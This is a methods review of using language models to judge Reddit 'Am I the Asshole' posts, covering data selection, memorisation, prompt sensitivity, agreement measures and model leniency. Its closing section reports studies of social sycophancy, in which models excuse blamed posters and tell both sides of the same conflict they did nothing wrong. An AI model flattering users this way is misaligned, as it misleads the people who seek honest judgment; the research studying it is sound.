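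Researchers' filters can also change the balance of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drop posts under 1,000 characters. Nguyen and colleagues found that NTA posts average 401 words and YTA posts 371, so a minimum length probably removes a larger share of YTA posts. A minimum number of comments should remove a larger share of NTA posts, because they attract fewer comments (79 on average, against 108 for YTA posts).

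Edits are harder to deal with. Posters sometimes add the verdict to the post ("you're right, I was the asshole"), which gives a judge model the answer. O'Brien tried to delete such remarks, yet "edit" was still among the five words that best predicted the verdict, apparently because people who are judged to be in the wrong come back to argue. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) leaves out every post with a marked edit, which prevents the leak but may disproportionately remove posters who were judged to be in the wrong. Lourie and colleagues had the best solution. They used the copy of each post that a bot on the forum puts in a comment when the post appears.

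Studying gender requires posts that state the author's gender, and Betti and colleagues found both gender and age in only 15.6% of posts. The share was 19% for stories about family and 10% for a topic that covers driving and games. They found 309 more posts with other gender tags, such as non-binary, and left them out. The 11,862 posts in the first benchmark passed a similar filter. Results from either sample apply to people who chose to state their gender.

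### What the posts show without any editing

Betti and colleagues used the forum's existing verdicts to test whether readers judge men more harshly. The odds of blame were 2.21 times as high for men as for women, and the gap appeared across topics and age groups. The gap might exist because readers are biased, or because men post stories in which they behaved worse.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked for pairs of similar stories, one by a man and one by a woman. They first trained a language model, BERT, to estimate from the text how likely the author was to be a man. This is a propensity in the sense used earlier. They removed the age and gender tags, and during training they swapped gendered words at random, so that "my wife" would not give the answer away. Then they paired posts that had similar propensities, the same topic and authors within five years of each other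 in age. The posts also had to be close in meaning, measured by the distance between their embeddings. Over the N pairs they calculated

SATT = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(M) − Yᵢ(F)],

where Y is 1 if the forum blamed the author and 0 if it didn't. SATT stands for "sample average treatment effect on the treated", which here means the effect of being a man for those men's stories that had a match.

A distance limit of 0.25 gave 699 pairs, covering 6% of the men's posts, and an effect of 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.10), or six extra blamed men per 100 pairs. With stricter limits the effect was smaller and not significant. Raters then read 100 of the 699 pairs and judged just over 60 similar. The effect was 0.03 (−0.10 to 0.16) among the similar pairs and 0.30 (0.14 to 0.46) among the others. Betti and colleagues conclude that poor matches produced the apparent bias, and that readers are not biased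 except perhaps in stories about friendship and relationships, where men did slightly worse.

The title of their paper is too confident. An interval from −0.10 to 0.16 is compatible with no bias, but also with 16 extra blamed men per 100, a very large effect on a forum that blames 22% of authors. The stricter limits also left fewer pairs, which makes any effect harder to detect. But the study shows convincingly that much of the raw gap comes from the stories, since the odds ratio falls from 2.21 to 1.52 among the 699 pairs.

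This gives more reason to doubt the first benchmark's estimate of GPT-4's gender bias. The gap between men and women on the forum persists within topics, so adjusting for topic probably did not remove the difference in conduct.

Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, studied wording in 22,795 posts, of which 59.7% were NTA and the rest YTA. The poster was the subject ("I was ...") of 45.8% of the passive sentences in NTA posts and 37.4% of those in YTA posts. The researchers had expected blamed posters to write "I was ..." more often, because laboratory work had suggested that passive sentences make a victim seem more responsible.

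The correlation can't show that the passive voice helps an author. Someone whose friend dropped her from a wedding party will write "I was removed", and readers will side with her because of what happened. Zhou and colleagues also point out that authors may choose their words to look innocent, or describe events differently when they feel guilty. To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher would have to rewrite the sentence without changing the facts and collect a second verdict.

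### Posts the model has already read

A judge model was probably trained on many of the older posts and their verdicts. The flair beside each story gives the verdict, and the comments repeat it. Reddit licenses its users' posts to AI companies, and Redact's *reddit sells your posts to train ai* quotes the AI training clause in the user agreement that took effect on July 1, 2026. All the posts in the first benchmark were more than three years old when GPT-4 judged them.

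If the model has memorised a verdict, its agreement with the crowd is weak evidence of how it would judge a new story. The problem is probably worst for popular posts, which other websites copy and discuss. It is much less serious when a study concerns only the model's own reactions, because the model's answers are then the truth that a causal method has to recover. But memorisation can still shrink the effect of changing a detail. Suppose the forum cleared a woman who refused to babysit, and a researcher rewrites the post so that she is a man. A model that recognises the story may repeat the old verdict, even if the same change would have affected its judgment more in a story it had never seen. The smaller effect is correct for that post but would be a misleading estimate for new ones.

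The usual remedy is to take posts from after the model's training data ends. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 for this reason. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 22,451 posts and their 684,360 comments. The posts date from July to December 2024, after the cutoff of the GPT model it tested. Such a set goes out of date when the next generation of models arrives, so researchers have to check the cutoff of each judge model. Even on new posts, a model may predict the crowd's judgments well because its training data included thousands of similar quarrels from the forum, though that is a real ability rather than recall of an answer.

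Chatbots may have written some recent posts. Reddit now requires automated accounts, including AI agents, to register and identify themselves, but the rule doesn't cover people who paste machine-written stories into ordinary accounts. How common this is on AITA is uncertain, but a judge model may react differently to prose that resembles its own. Posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are nearly free of this problem, but they are the most likely to be in models' training data. If resources allow, a study should use posts from both periods and compare the results.

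### Consent, deletion and access

People who posted on AITA agreed to Reddit's terms, but not to take part in research. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) acknowledges that they may not have expected their posts to be used this way. Many later change their minds about being public. In Reagle's samples, posters had deleted between 43% and 49% of AITA posts. Most of the 30 Reddit users Reagle interviewed were not very worried about surviving copies, as long as nobody could easily connect those copies with the rest of their activity. However, only about 7% of the people Reagle contacted replied, and those who value their privacy may have been the least likely to answer.

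*Carefully Using 'Big-but-Intimate Data'* (Reagle, 2026) proposes a middle course between using public posts freely and asking every author for consent. Researchers would avoid quoting the gravest disclosures, disguise moderate ones, and give authors a chance to object before quoting them at length. These limits would hardly restrict a study of verdicts, because its results are mostly averages and its examples can be paraphrased.

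Reddit data has become harder to get. Pushshift, an archive, supplied posts or their identifiers for most of the older collections. It has since lost access to Reddit's API, partly because it was slow to honour deletion requests, according to *On TheoryOfReddit*. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* now requires explicit approval for collecting data through the API. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit* tested the API and found that it is free for research but can't retrieve everything or filter by date. A team can therefore gather new posts as they appear, but would struggle to rebuild a sample from 2019. OpenMined's *reddit for researchers beta program is growing* describes a separate trial program for academics.

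Scraping Reddit without permission breaks its rules, and Reddit is suing companies over it. Its lawsuit against the search company Perplexity and the scraping service SerpApi may proceed (MediaPost, *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*, 2026). In September 2026, a federal judge found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement (Rijo, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, 2026). Academics who scrape Reddit without permission would also be breaking its rules.

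Reddit also forbids apps to keep local copies of posts that users have deleted, which conflicts with keeping a benchmark fixed. Researchers can publish only the posts' identifiers and let others download whatever remains. At the deletion rates Reagle measured, a second team would recover little more than half of the stories. Some people said they deleted posts because of hostile comments, so the missing stories would probably include more from people the forum had blamed.

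## Asking the model for a verdict

The wording of the request, the answer format and the model's settings can all change the verdict, sometimes more than editing the story being judged does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured these effects on AITA posts in a March 2026 study, using judge models from 2024 and 2025.

### How often verdicts change

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 11 edited versions of each of the 2,939 posts from early 2025. Three versions made surface changes, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view, one by retelling the story in the third person and the other by removing all references to Reddit while keeping the first person. Six added a sentence meant to persuade the judge. Four judge models gave 129,156 verdicts on the edited stories, each time choosing one of five labels, which were either the forum's own or equivalents. They also judged each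 original three times, and the most common of the three verdicts served as the reference.

Overall, 12.4% of the verdicts on edited stories differed from the reference. The table gives the flip rate for each kind of edit and the share of original stories on which a model's three runs did not all give the same verdict.

| Judge model | Three runs disagree | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion |
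|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the first column, which runs from 4% to 13%, as the noise floor, and conclude that surface edits mostly stay within it. This floor is too high, because three runs have three chances to disagree, while the models judged each edited story only once. If a model departs from its usual verdict on 2% of runs, about 6% of stories will show a disagreement among three runs, but only about 2% of edited stories will differ by chance. For stories with two plausible labels, the right floor is between one third and two thirds of the published figure, or roughly 3% to 5.5% on average. GPT-4.1's flip rate of 7.3% exceeds even its published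 floor. Surface edits therefore probably change a few verdicts in every hundred.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, with flip rates of 27.3% for the third person and 21.3% for the plain first person. Some of this effect may come from differences in the question rather than the story. The published prompts use the forum's labels with full definitions for the original posts, but new labels, such as "Main_At_Fault", with shorter definitions for the retold versions. To isolate the effect of the narrator's voice, a study should use one set of labels throughout.

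The largest shift came when narrators reported that other people thought them wrong, which raised blame by 4.3 percentage points. Saying that the other party often behaved like this was the most effective way to move blame to that party. Insisting on their own innocence backfired, and narrators who did so were blamed more, by 1.9 points. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody, but when his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. Such changes in verdict aren't clearly errors, since friends' opinions and past behaviour are some evidence about who was at fault.

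Some stories are much less stable than others. To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 stories to each model 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of the answers:

NE = −(1/ln K) Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where K = 5 is the number of labels and pₖ is the share of draws with label k. NE is 0 if all the draws agree and 1 if the five labels are equally common. Suppose 15 draws give NTA nine times, NAH four times and ESH twice. The shares are 0.600, 0.267 and 0.133, the sum of −p ln p is 0.93, and dividing by ln 5 = 1.609 gives an NE of 0.58. With 14 NTA and one ESH, it would be 0.15. The models' averages ran from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. The measure treats all labels as equally far apart, so a split between YTA and ESH, which both blame the author, counts as much as a split between YTA and NTA.

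Verdicts on high-entropy stories also flipped more often after an edit. The estimated chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at an NE of 0.05, depending on the model, and 35% to 55% at 0.4. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were less stable than verdicts that blamed one party. However, the published flip rates for individual labels imply an overall rate well above 12.4%, so only their order is safe to use.

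Unrelated text placed before a story can also change the verdict, at least for small models. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed 60 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant texts and pictures, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. On 250 AITA posts, the unpleasant texts raised Gemma 3 4B's probability of blaming everyone by 7.1 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's verdicts did not shift significantly. On short scenarios with an obviously better option, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B over 30 points less likely to choose it. Most of that drop came from adding any unrelated text, since no model's results with unpleasant and neutral texts differed by much more than 10 points. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and letting them reason first reduced the effect but did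 not remove it. It is safest to send each story in a new conversation that contains only the instructions and the story.

### The role, the scale and the examples

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role. In the first benchmark, GPT-4 had the role of an average person, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva's prompt describes the model as a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas. The role should fit the study's claim, so researchers should use the average-person role when they want to make predictions about people and a neutral request when they want facts about the model.

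Small changes of role may have little effect on a model's verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Llama 3.1 70B changed 14% of its answers when they asked which option was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving", but it changed 11% when they altered only the punctuation between parts of the prompt.

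Leaving out the instructions has a far larger effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent only the story, the models often gave advice instead of a judgment. A second model sorted the replies into the five labels, and 9.2% of the replies blamed the narrator alone, compared with 38.2% under the standard prompt.

The model's answer can be a label or a number. Only a label shows whether blame is shared, but a number is more useful for estimating effects, because an edit that raises a story's score from 55 to 60 may not change its label.

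Numerical ratings also seem less sensitive than yes/no answers to how the question is asked. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million calls. Each model rated the options in response to 24 versions of the request, which varied in scale, direction and wording. On a scale from −1 to 1, the spread across versions was between 0.10 and 0.21, while yes/no questions produced biases of up to 0.91.

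A yes/no question is risky because the model may favour one of the words. Let p₊ be the probability that it blames the author when "yes" means blame ("Was the author at fault?"), and p₋ the probability when "no" means blame ("Was the author blameless?"). Huang separates the judgment, z, from the pull of the word, b:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

If a model blames the author 30% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second, then z = 0.2, a slight leaning towards blame, and b = −0.6, a strong pull towards "no". Either question alone would have been misleading. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a combined bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the printed options. GPT-5.6 Luna had a bias of only −0.08 in this test, but when the answers were labelled A and B, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whichever letter stood for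 it. A balanced pair of yes/no questions can therefore miss a large bias.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge? (2025)*, a study of models that grade other models' answers, finds that a judge's numerical scores can contradict its own choice between two answers, and suggests that a poorly calibrated internal scale may be the cause. The difference between two scores from the same prompt is more informative than a single score such as 62, which means little by itself.

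Sample answers show the model how to use the scale, but they also suggest a standard of judgment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their judges only a definition of each label. If a numerical scale needs examples, the examples should leave out the treatment. An example in which a furious author scores 90 would teach the model the effect that the study is meant to measure.

### The order of the answer and the place of the instructions

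A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so a written explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the effect of this order on 1,200 stories, 100 original and 1,100 edited. They also tried moving the instructions to the system message, a separate field for standing instructions, and sending the story alone. The protocol study produced 14,400 further verdicts. The table shows how often each change altered the verdict on the 100 originals.

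| Judge model | Explanation first | System message | Story alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Structured prompts agreed with each other only 67.6% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.55), and only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict under all three new protocols. Those three protocols evidently include presenting the story alone. The standard prompt and the two other structured prompts all agreed on 59% to 68% of cases, depending on the model.

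These figures overstate how much the prompt matters for typical posts, because the sample has equal numbers of stories for each of four verdicts. In the full set, 56% of verdicts blamed only the other party, and those are the most stable. Reweighting the sample to match that share would lower the proportion of verdicts that vary across the four protocols from about 71% to about 58%.

The individual comparisons also have two problems. The system-message version shortens the label definitions, so it doesn't test placement alone. The model that sorted the free-form replies matched one human rater on only 48% of them and another on 56%, although it did much better when deciding only whether a reply blamed the narrator.

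Whether the verdict should come before or after the explanation depends on how the study reads the answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that removing the explanation generally made judges worse on easy items and had mixed effects on hard ones. If the provider reveals the probabilities of the first token (a word or part of a word), putting the verdict first lets researchers see how close the decision was from a single call.

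A model's first token may not be a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 models comparing pairs of responses began their replies with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. When the researchers forced a verdict from the first token in these cases, swapping the two responses changed it 90% of the time, compared with 48% when they let the model write its reply.

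Even when a reasoning model's answer starts with the verdict, the model may already have reasoned about it. Reasoning seems to have a modest effect on moral verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 short scenarios with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. The majority verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

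The choice of prompt still matters when models reason. In the protocol study, reasoning raised agreement among the three structured prompts by only 1.4 percentage points for Claude 3.7 and 2.7 for DeepSeek. Researchers also need to check that the model reasoned at all, because at its low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99% of Huang's calls.

Instructions can go in the system message or with the story, and neither place is more correct. The system message keeps them separate from the story, which may contain its author's requests to the reader. Researchers should put the instructions in the same place for every version of a story.

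### Draws, refusals and the cut-off

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At 0, a model should always choose the most likely word, which makes results easier to repeat, but some providers don't allow that setting. Madur couldn't use it with extended thinking on Anthropic's interface, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at 1.0. A temperature of 0 also doesn't guarantee identical answers. In Madur's ten set-ups, some of them at 0, between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios received different verdicts across three runs. That range is the closest thing to a baseline for random variation in models from 2026, though short textbook scenarios are probably easier to judge consistently than AITA posts.

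The number of draws should depend on what the study estimates. Suppose the effect of a treatment varies between stories with standard deviation σ_τ, and repeated scores for one text vary with standard deviation σ. With N stories and k draws for each of the two versions, the standard error of the average effect is

√[(σ_τ² + 2σ²/k)/N].

With σ_τ = 6 points, σ = 5 points and a budget of 2,000 calls, one draw per version on 1,000 stories gives a standard error of 0.29 points, while five draws per version on 200 stories give 0.48. More stories are therefore better than more draws for estimating an average effect. But a benchmark that checks predictions for individual stories needs repeated draws to estimate each story's potential outcomes accurately.

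Some calls return no verdict. Madur lost 37 of 3,000 calls to errors and malformed replies. In the protocol study, DeepSeek R1 failed on 9.5% of the prompts that asked for the explanation first and on 0.3% of those that asked for the verdict first.

Refusals are a bigger problem because they depend on the story. If a model refuses more angry stories than calm ones, dropping the refusals leaves two different sets of stories, which brings back the confounding that the second query was meant to remove. Researchers should drop both versions of a story if the model refuses either one. They can also recalculate the effect with each missing score set to the lowest possible value and then to the highest.

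Forcing a model to answer can distort the results more than a missing answer would. To prevent replies such as "I cannot choose", Oh and Demberg added the instruction "Never ever start your response with 'I'". With that instruction, Llama 2 7B gave a different answer in 87% of the cases they could compare.

Huang instead let models state a decision in their own words, and kept "no clear commitment" as a category. The models committed to a decision in 97.5% of replies, and two transcribing models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. This worked much better than sorting free-form replies to AITA posts, presumably because the models had to choose between two stated courses of action.

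A model that transcribes a comment's verdict must also ignore the comment's tone. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite Reddit comments that blamed an AITA poster to make the comments sound more understanding. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored higher than the originals on common measures of undue deference to the user.

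Comparing numerical scores with the forum's verdicts requires a cut-off above which an author counts as at fault. The cut-off in the first benchmark was meant to make the model blame the same share of authors as the crowd did. Researchers who use this method should set the cut-off on posts that they leave out of the comparison.

The cut-off also affects flip rates. An edit that adds five points to every score flips only the stories that were less than five points below the cut-off, which may be 2% or 20% of all the stories. A flip rate is therefore a poor measure of an effect's size, and the mean change in score should be reported with it. When the verdicts are labels, the natural division is between those that blame the narrator (YTA and ESH) and those that don't (NTA and NAH). Of the flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found after edits to the story, 58% crossed that division.

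### Is there a stable verdict to measure?

Oh and Demberg come close to the view that models have no moral verdicts, only reactions to prompts. They re-examined a 2024 experiment by Kazuhiro Takemoto, who had reported that models mostly share people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare. In the experiment's data, the option that spared men rather than women was "Case 1" three times out of four, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer men. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of Llama 2 7B's apparent preferences. Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier claims about models' moral judgments are untenable.

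They then balanced the options and put each question in 16 forms. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models in this test, gave the same answer to all 16 forms for 12.6% of the questions. This figure exaggerates its inconsistency, since even a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time, whatever the form, would do so for only 44% of questions. Llama 3.1 70B also fairly consistently spared people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

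The order of the options still affects newer models' verdicts. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.2 and four other models to pick the worse of two wrongs, drawn from seven kinds, and checked whether their choices fitted a ranking. Reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 sets. In one set, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

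When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all the sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking with physical harm at the top. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets, so averaging over prompts can produce a ranking that no individual prompt does. The 26 out of 30 probably exaggerates the instability, though. A ranking counts as different even if only two closely matched wrongs change places. The team also read the choices from first tokens with reasoning off, which can inflate order effects.

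Huang argues that the response format affects the measurement, but that researchers can measure the judgment separately from the format. Ratings, balanced yes/no questions and transcribed free text produced similar rankings of the dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87 between free text and each of the other two. Wording mattered most where the model's judgment was nearly balanced, and hardly at all where it clearly favored one side. The high-entropy AITA stories showed a similar pattern. But the dilemmas were well known, so they may have been in the models' training data, and scores can differ between formats even when the rankings are highly correlated.

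Huang's position is better supported, at least for stories on which a model leans clearly. For other stories, the model gives only a distribution of verdicts that depends on the prompt. Researchers can still use these verdicts to test causal methods, because a fixed prompt defines an outcome they can query again, with only run-to-run noise. To make a claim about the model in general, they need several prompts.

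Claims about effects, such as that a model judges anger more harshly, are harder to assess. If a prompt raises every score by five points, the rise cancels out when we subtract one version's score from the other's. But if the prompt also changes how much anger affects the score, the difference changes too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found only limited evidence that the prompt's influence depends on the kind of edit (p = 0.19 for the story alone, 0.04 for explanation first). This is mildly encouraging, but they compared rates of agreement, not effect sizes.

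The wording of an experimental treatment can change its effect. In *Same Facts, Different Updates (2026)*, models chose which of two patients to treat, then were given new information about them. Moralised wording doubled how often GPT-5.2 changed its choice when the information concerned wealth, but made almost no difference when it concerned caregiving.

### A protocol

1. Decide whether the verdicts are to describe the model or to predict people, and choose the role to match.
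2. Write one prompt with one set of labels or one scale. Use it for every version of every story, each time in a new conversation.
3. Ask for a number as the main outcome. If the study also needs a label, get it in a separate call so that neither answer influences the other.
4. Record the full prompt, the exact model identifier, the dates of the calls, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the reasoning tokens used. The dates matter because Huang documents a case in which a model's behaviour changed while its identifier did not.
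5. Run the unchanged prompt several times on about 200 stories. Calculate the noise floor exactly as you calculate the flip rate, with one new run against the reference verdict.
6. Repeat the analysis on a subset with the scale reversed, with the explanation first and with the instructions moved. Report the effect under each prompt before you average them.
7. Count refusals and failed calls separately for each version of the stories, and keep or drop the versions together.
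8. Fix any cut-off on separate posts before you look at the edited stories, and report the mean change in score beside the flip rate.

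## Checking the verdicts against people's

A judge model's verdicts can be perfectly consistent and still differ from people's. Anyone who wants to use them to predict people's verdicts has to compare the two on the original stories. How closely they match depends a good deal on the measure of agreement.

### Measures of agreement

For labels, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of stories on which the model and the crowd choose the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance, and Krippendorff's alpha does something similar for any number of judges:

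α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and Dₑ is the rate we would see if we pooled everyone's labels and dealt them out again at random. Because it pools the labels, alpha penalises two judges for using them in different proportions, and it can fall below zero for that reason alone.

For scores, researchers usually report a correlation. The invented ratings below, from 0 (blameless) to 100 (entirely at fault), show what it misses.

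| What the author did | People's mean score | Model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot a friend's birthday | 28 | 11 | −17 |
| Left a dinner early without a word | 41 | 26 | −15 |
| Read a partner's messages | 52 | 36 | −16 |
| Skipped a sister's wedding | 63 | 47 | −16 |
| Spent a flatmate's rent money | 74 | 58 | −16 |

The correlation between the model's scores and people's is 0.999, yet every model score is at least 15 points too low. Correlation measures only how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line as they rise and fall together, so it ignores any constant shift or stretch. The mean absolute difference, which is the average size of the gaps regardless of sign, is 16 points. With a cut-off of 50, people blame three of the authors and the model blames one. An analyst who had people's scores for a few stories could easily correct this particular model by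 adding 16 to its scores for the rest.

None of these measures shows whether the model reproduces people's disagreement. Suppose 60% of readers clear an author and the model clears her in 95 of 100 runs. The majority verdicts match, but the proportions differ by 0.35. With more than two labels, the equivalent figure is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of people and of model runs that give label k.

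### Seven models on the same posts

*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) gives the fullest comparison of labels. It predates the same pair's study of edited stories. They showed seven models 10,826 AITA posts from October 2022 to March 2023, a period they chose to avoid the models' training data. Each model picked one of the forum's five labels and explained its choice in a paragraph, three times per post, or twice for GPT-4.

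| Judge | NTA | YTA | Agreement with itself (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's top comment | 76.4% | 17% | |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.65 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | 0.37 |

All seven models are now obsolete. Of these, GPT-4 agreed with Reddit best, but the alpha was only 0.34. Based on the shares in the table, that means they gave the same label to roughly 73% of posts, slightly fewer than a program that always answered NTA would match. GPT-4 used NTA and YTA in nearly the same proportions as Reddit, but often on different posts.

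Agreement between models was also low and generally well below each model's agreement with itself. The alpha was 0.31 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and 0.13 between GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku.

Llama 2 and Mistral had negative alphas with every other model. A negative alpha can come entirely from a habit of using one label, so Sachdeva and van Nuenen go too far in interpreting these values as systematic disagreement. A program that assigned labels at random in Llama 2's proportions would have an alpha of about −0.4 with Reddit. The researchers found a likely reason for Mistral's habit. In its explanations, Mistral focused on whether it was fair to call anybody an "asshole", whereas the forum's users treat the word as shorthand for being at fault. A prompt that asks about fault directly should avoid this problem.

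Sachdeva and van Nuenen also counted how many of the seven models gave each label. The more models gave NTA, the larger the share of Reddit commenters who had given it, and the same was true of YTA. Repeated runs of a single model gave a similar result, except with Llama 2 and Gemma. This is evidence that the models' labels carry information about how people split. It doesn't establish Sachdeva and van Nuenen's stronger conclusion that a group of models approximates the forum's consensus, because two quantities can rise together and still be far apart, as with the five invented scores.

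### Are the models lenient?

Li and colleagues tested five newer models on their 847 uncontested posts. They told each model that it was an impartial evaluator and asked whether the post's author had "acted like an asshole", yes or no. The first two columns of figures show how often each model agreed with the forum.

| Judge model | Authors the forum blamed | Authors the forum cleared | Sensitivity (d′) | Bar for blame (c) |
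|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.5% | 87.0% | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% | 1.6 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% | 1.3 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% | 1.2 | 0.44 |

The last two columns apply a standard calculation from signal detection theory to those percentages. Let H be the share of blamed authors whom the model also blames, and F the share of cleared authors whom it blames. Let z turn a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve. Then

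d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The first measures how well the model separates the two groups. The second measures how strong the case must be before the model blames anyone, where 0 is neutral and positive values mean the model blames less readily. o4-mini excused almost half of the authors whom the forum had blamed and Gemini only about a quarter, but the two were equally good at telling blamed authors from cleared ones. The difference was in their thresholds. With numerical scores, a researcher can correct the threshold by moving the cut-off, but that doesn't improve poor sensitivity.

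When the five models voted, the majority cleared 155 of 431 blamed authors (36.0%) and blamed 38 of 382 cleared ones (9.9%). Li and colleagues call this a systematic bias towards leniency. But their collection is 54% YTA, and the forum blames far fewer authors than that. Of 1,000 posts in the forum's usual mix, it would clear about 790 authors and blame 210. With the same error rates, the models would wrongly clear 76 and wrongly blame 78, so they would blame almost exactly as many people as the forum does. (Error rates on ordinary posts may differ, since the researchers removed contested cases.)

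Both descriptions are correct, and they matter to different users. Someone the forum would blame has a good chance of being cleared by a model, which is a serious flaw in an adviser. A researcher predicting what share of authors the forum will blame may see no leniency. The seven older models weren't all lenient either, as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were much harsher than Reddit.

The language of a post can also change a model's verdict. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 translate the posts into Chinese and asked all five models again. On the posts that the forum had judged YTA, the share that DeepSeek and Qwen condemned fell by over 20%, while Claude's verdicts were stable. DeepSeek was both translator and judge, and its translations may have softened what the posters did. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Claude read the same translations and hardly changed its verdicts. Until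 someone repeats the test with an independent translator, agreement measured in English should count as evidence about English only.

### Siding with whoever tells the story

Models may be lenient because they treat the person who wrote an AITA post as a user who wants support. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them excessively. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would abandon a correct answer to please someone. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to cases with no fact to check. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in company.

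The ELEPHANT benchmark includes 2,000 YTA posts and 2,000 NTA posts. Eight models from 2023 to 2025 answered them, either freely or with one of the two labels. GPT-4o judged whether each free reply implied that the poster had done anything wrong. It counted even a passing acknowledgement of fault as blame, so the free replies can only understate how often models excuse people. On average, the models cleared 42% of the posters whom the forum had blamed (range 18% to 65%).

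The same group tested 11 models for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. On 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster, the models endorsed the poster's conduct 51% of the time. The paper compares this with a human rate of 0%, but that rate is 0% because the posts were chosen for their verdicts, and some commenters will have disagreed with many of those verdicts. On general requests for advice, which were not selected this way, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so 48% more often.

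These figures cannot distinguish sycophancy from a general reluctance to blame. A judge who thinks "asshole" is a harsh word will excuse many authors, whoever is asking. A better test presents the same conflict twice, once from each party's side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats excusing both narrators as the clearest sign of sycophancy, because the two verdicts contradict each other. When the benchmark's creators ran this test on 11 models, in 48% of cases the models told both the party at fault and the wronged party that they were not wrong.

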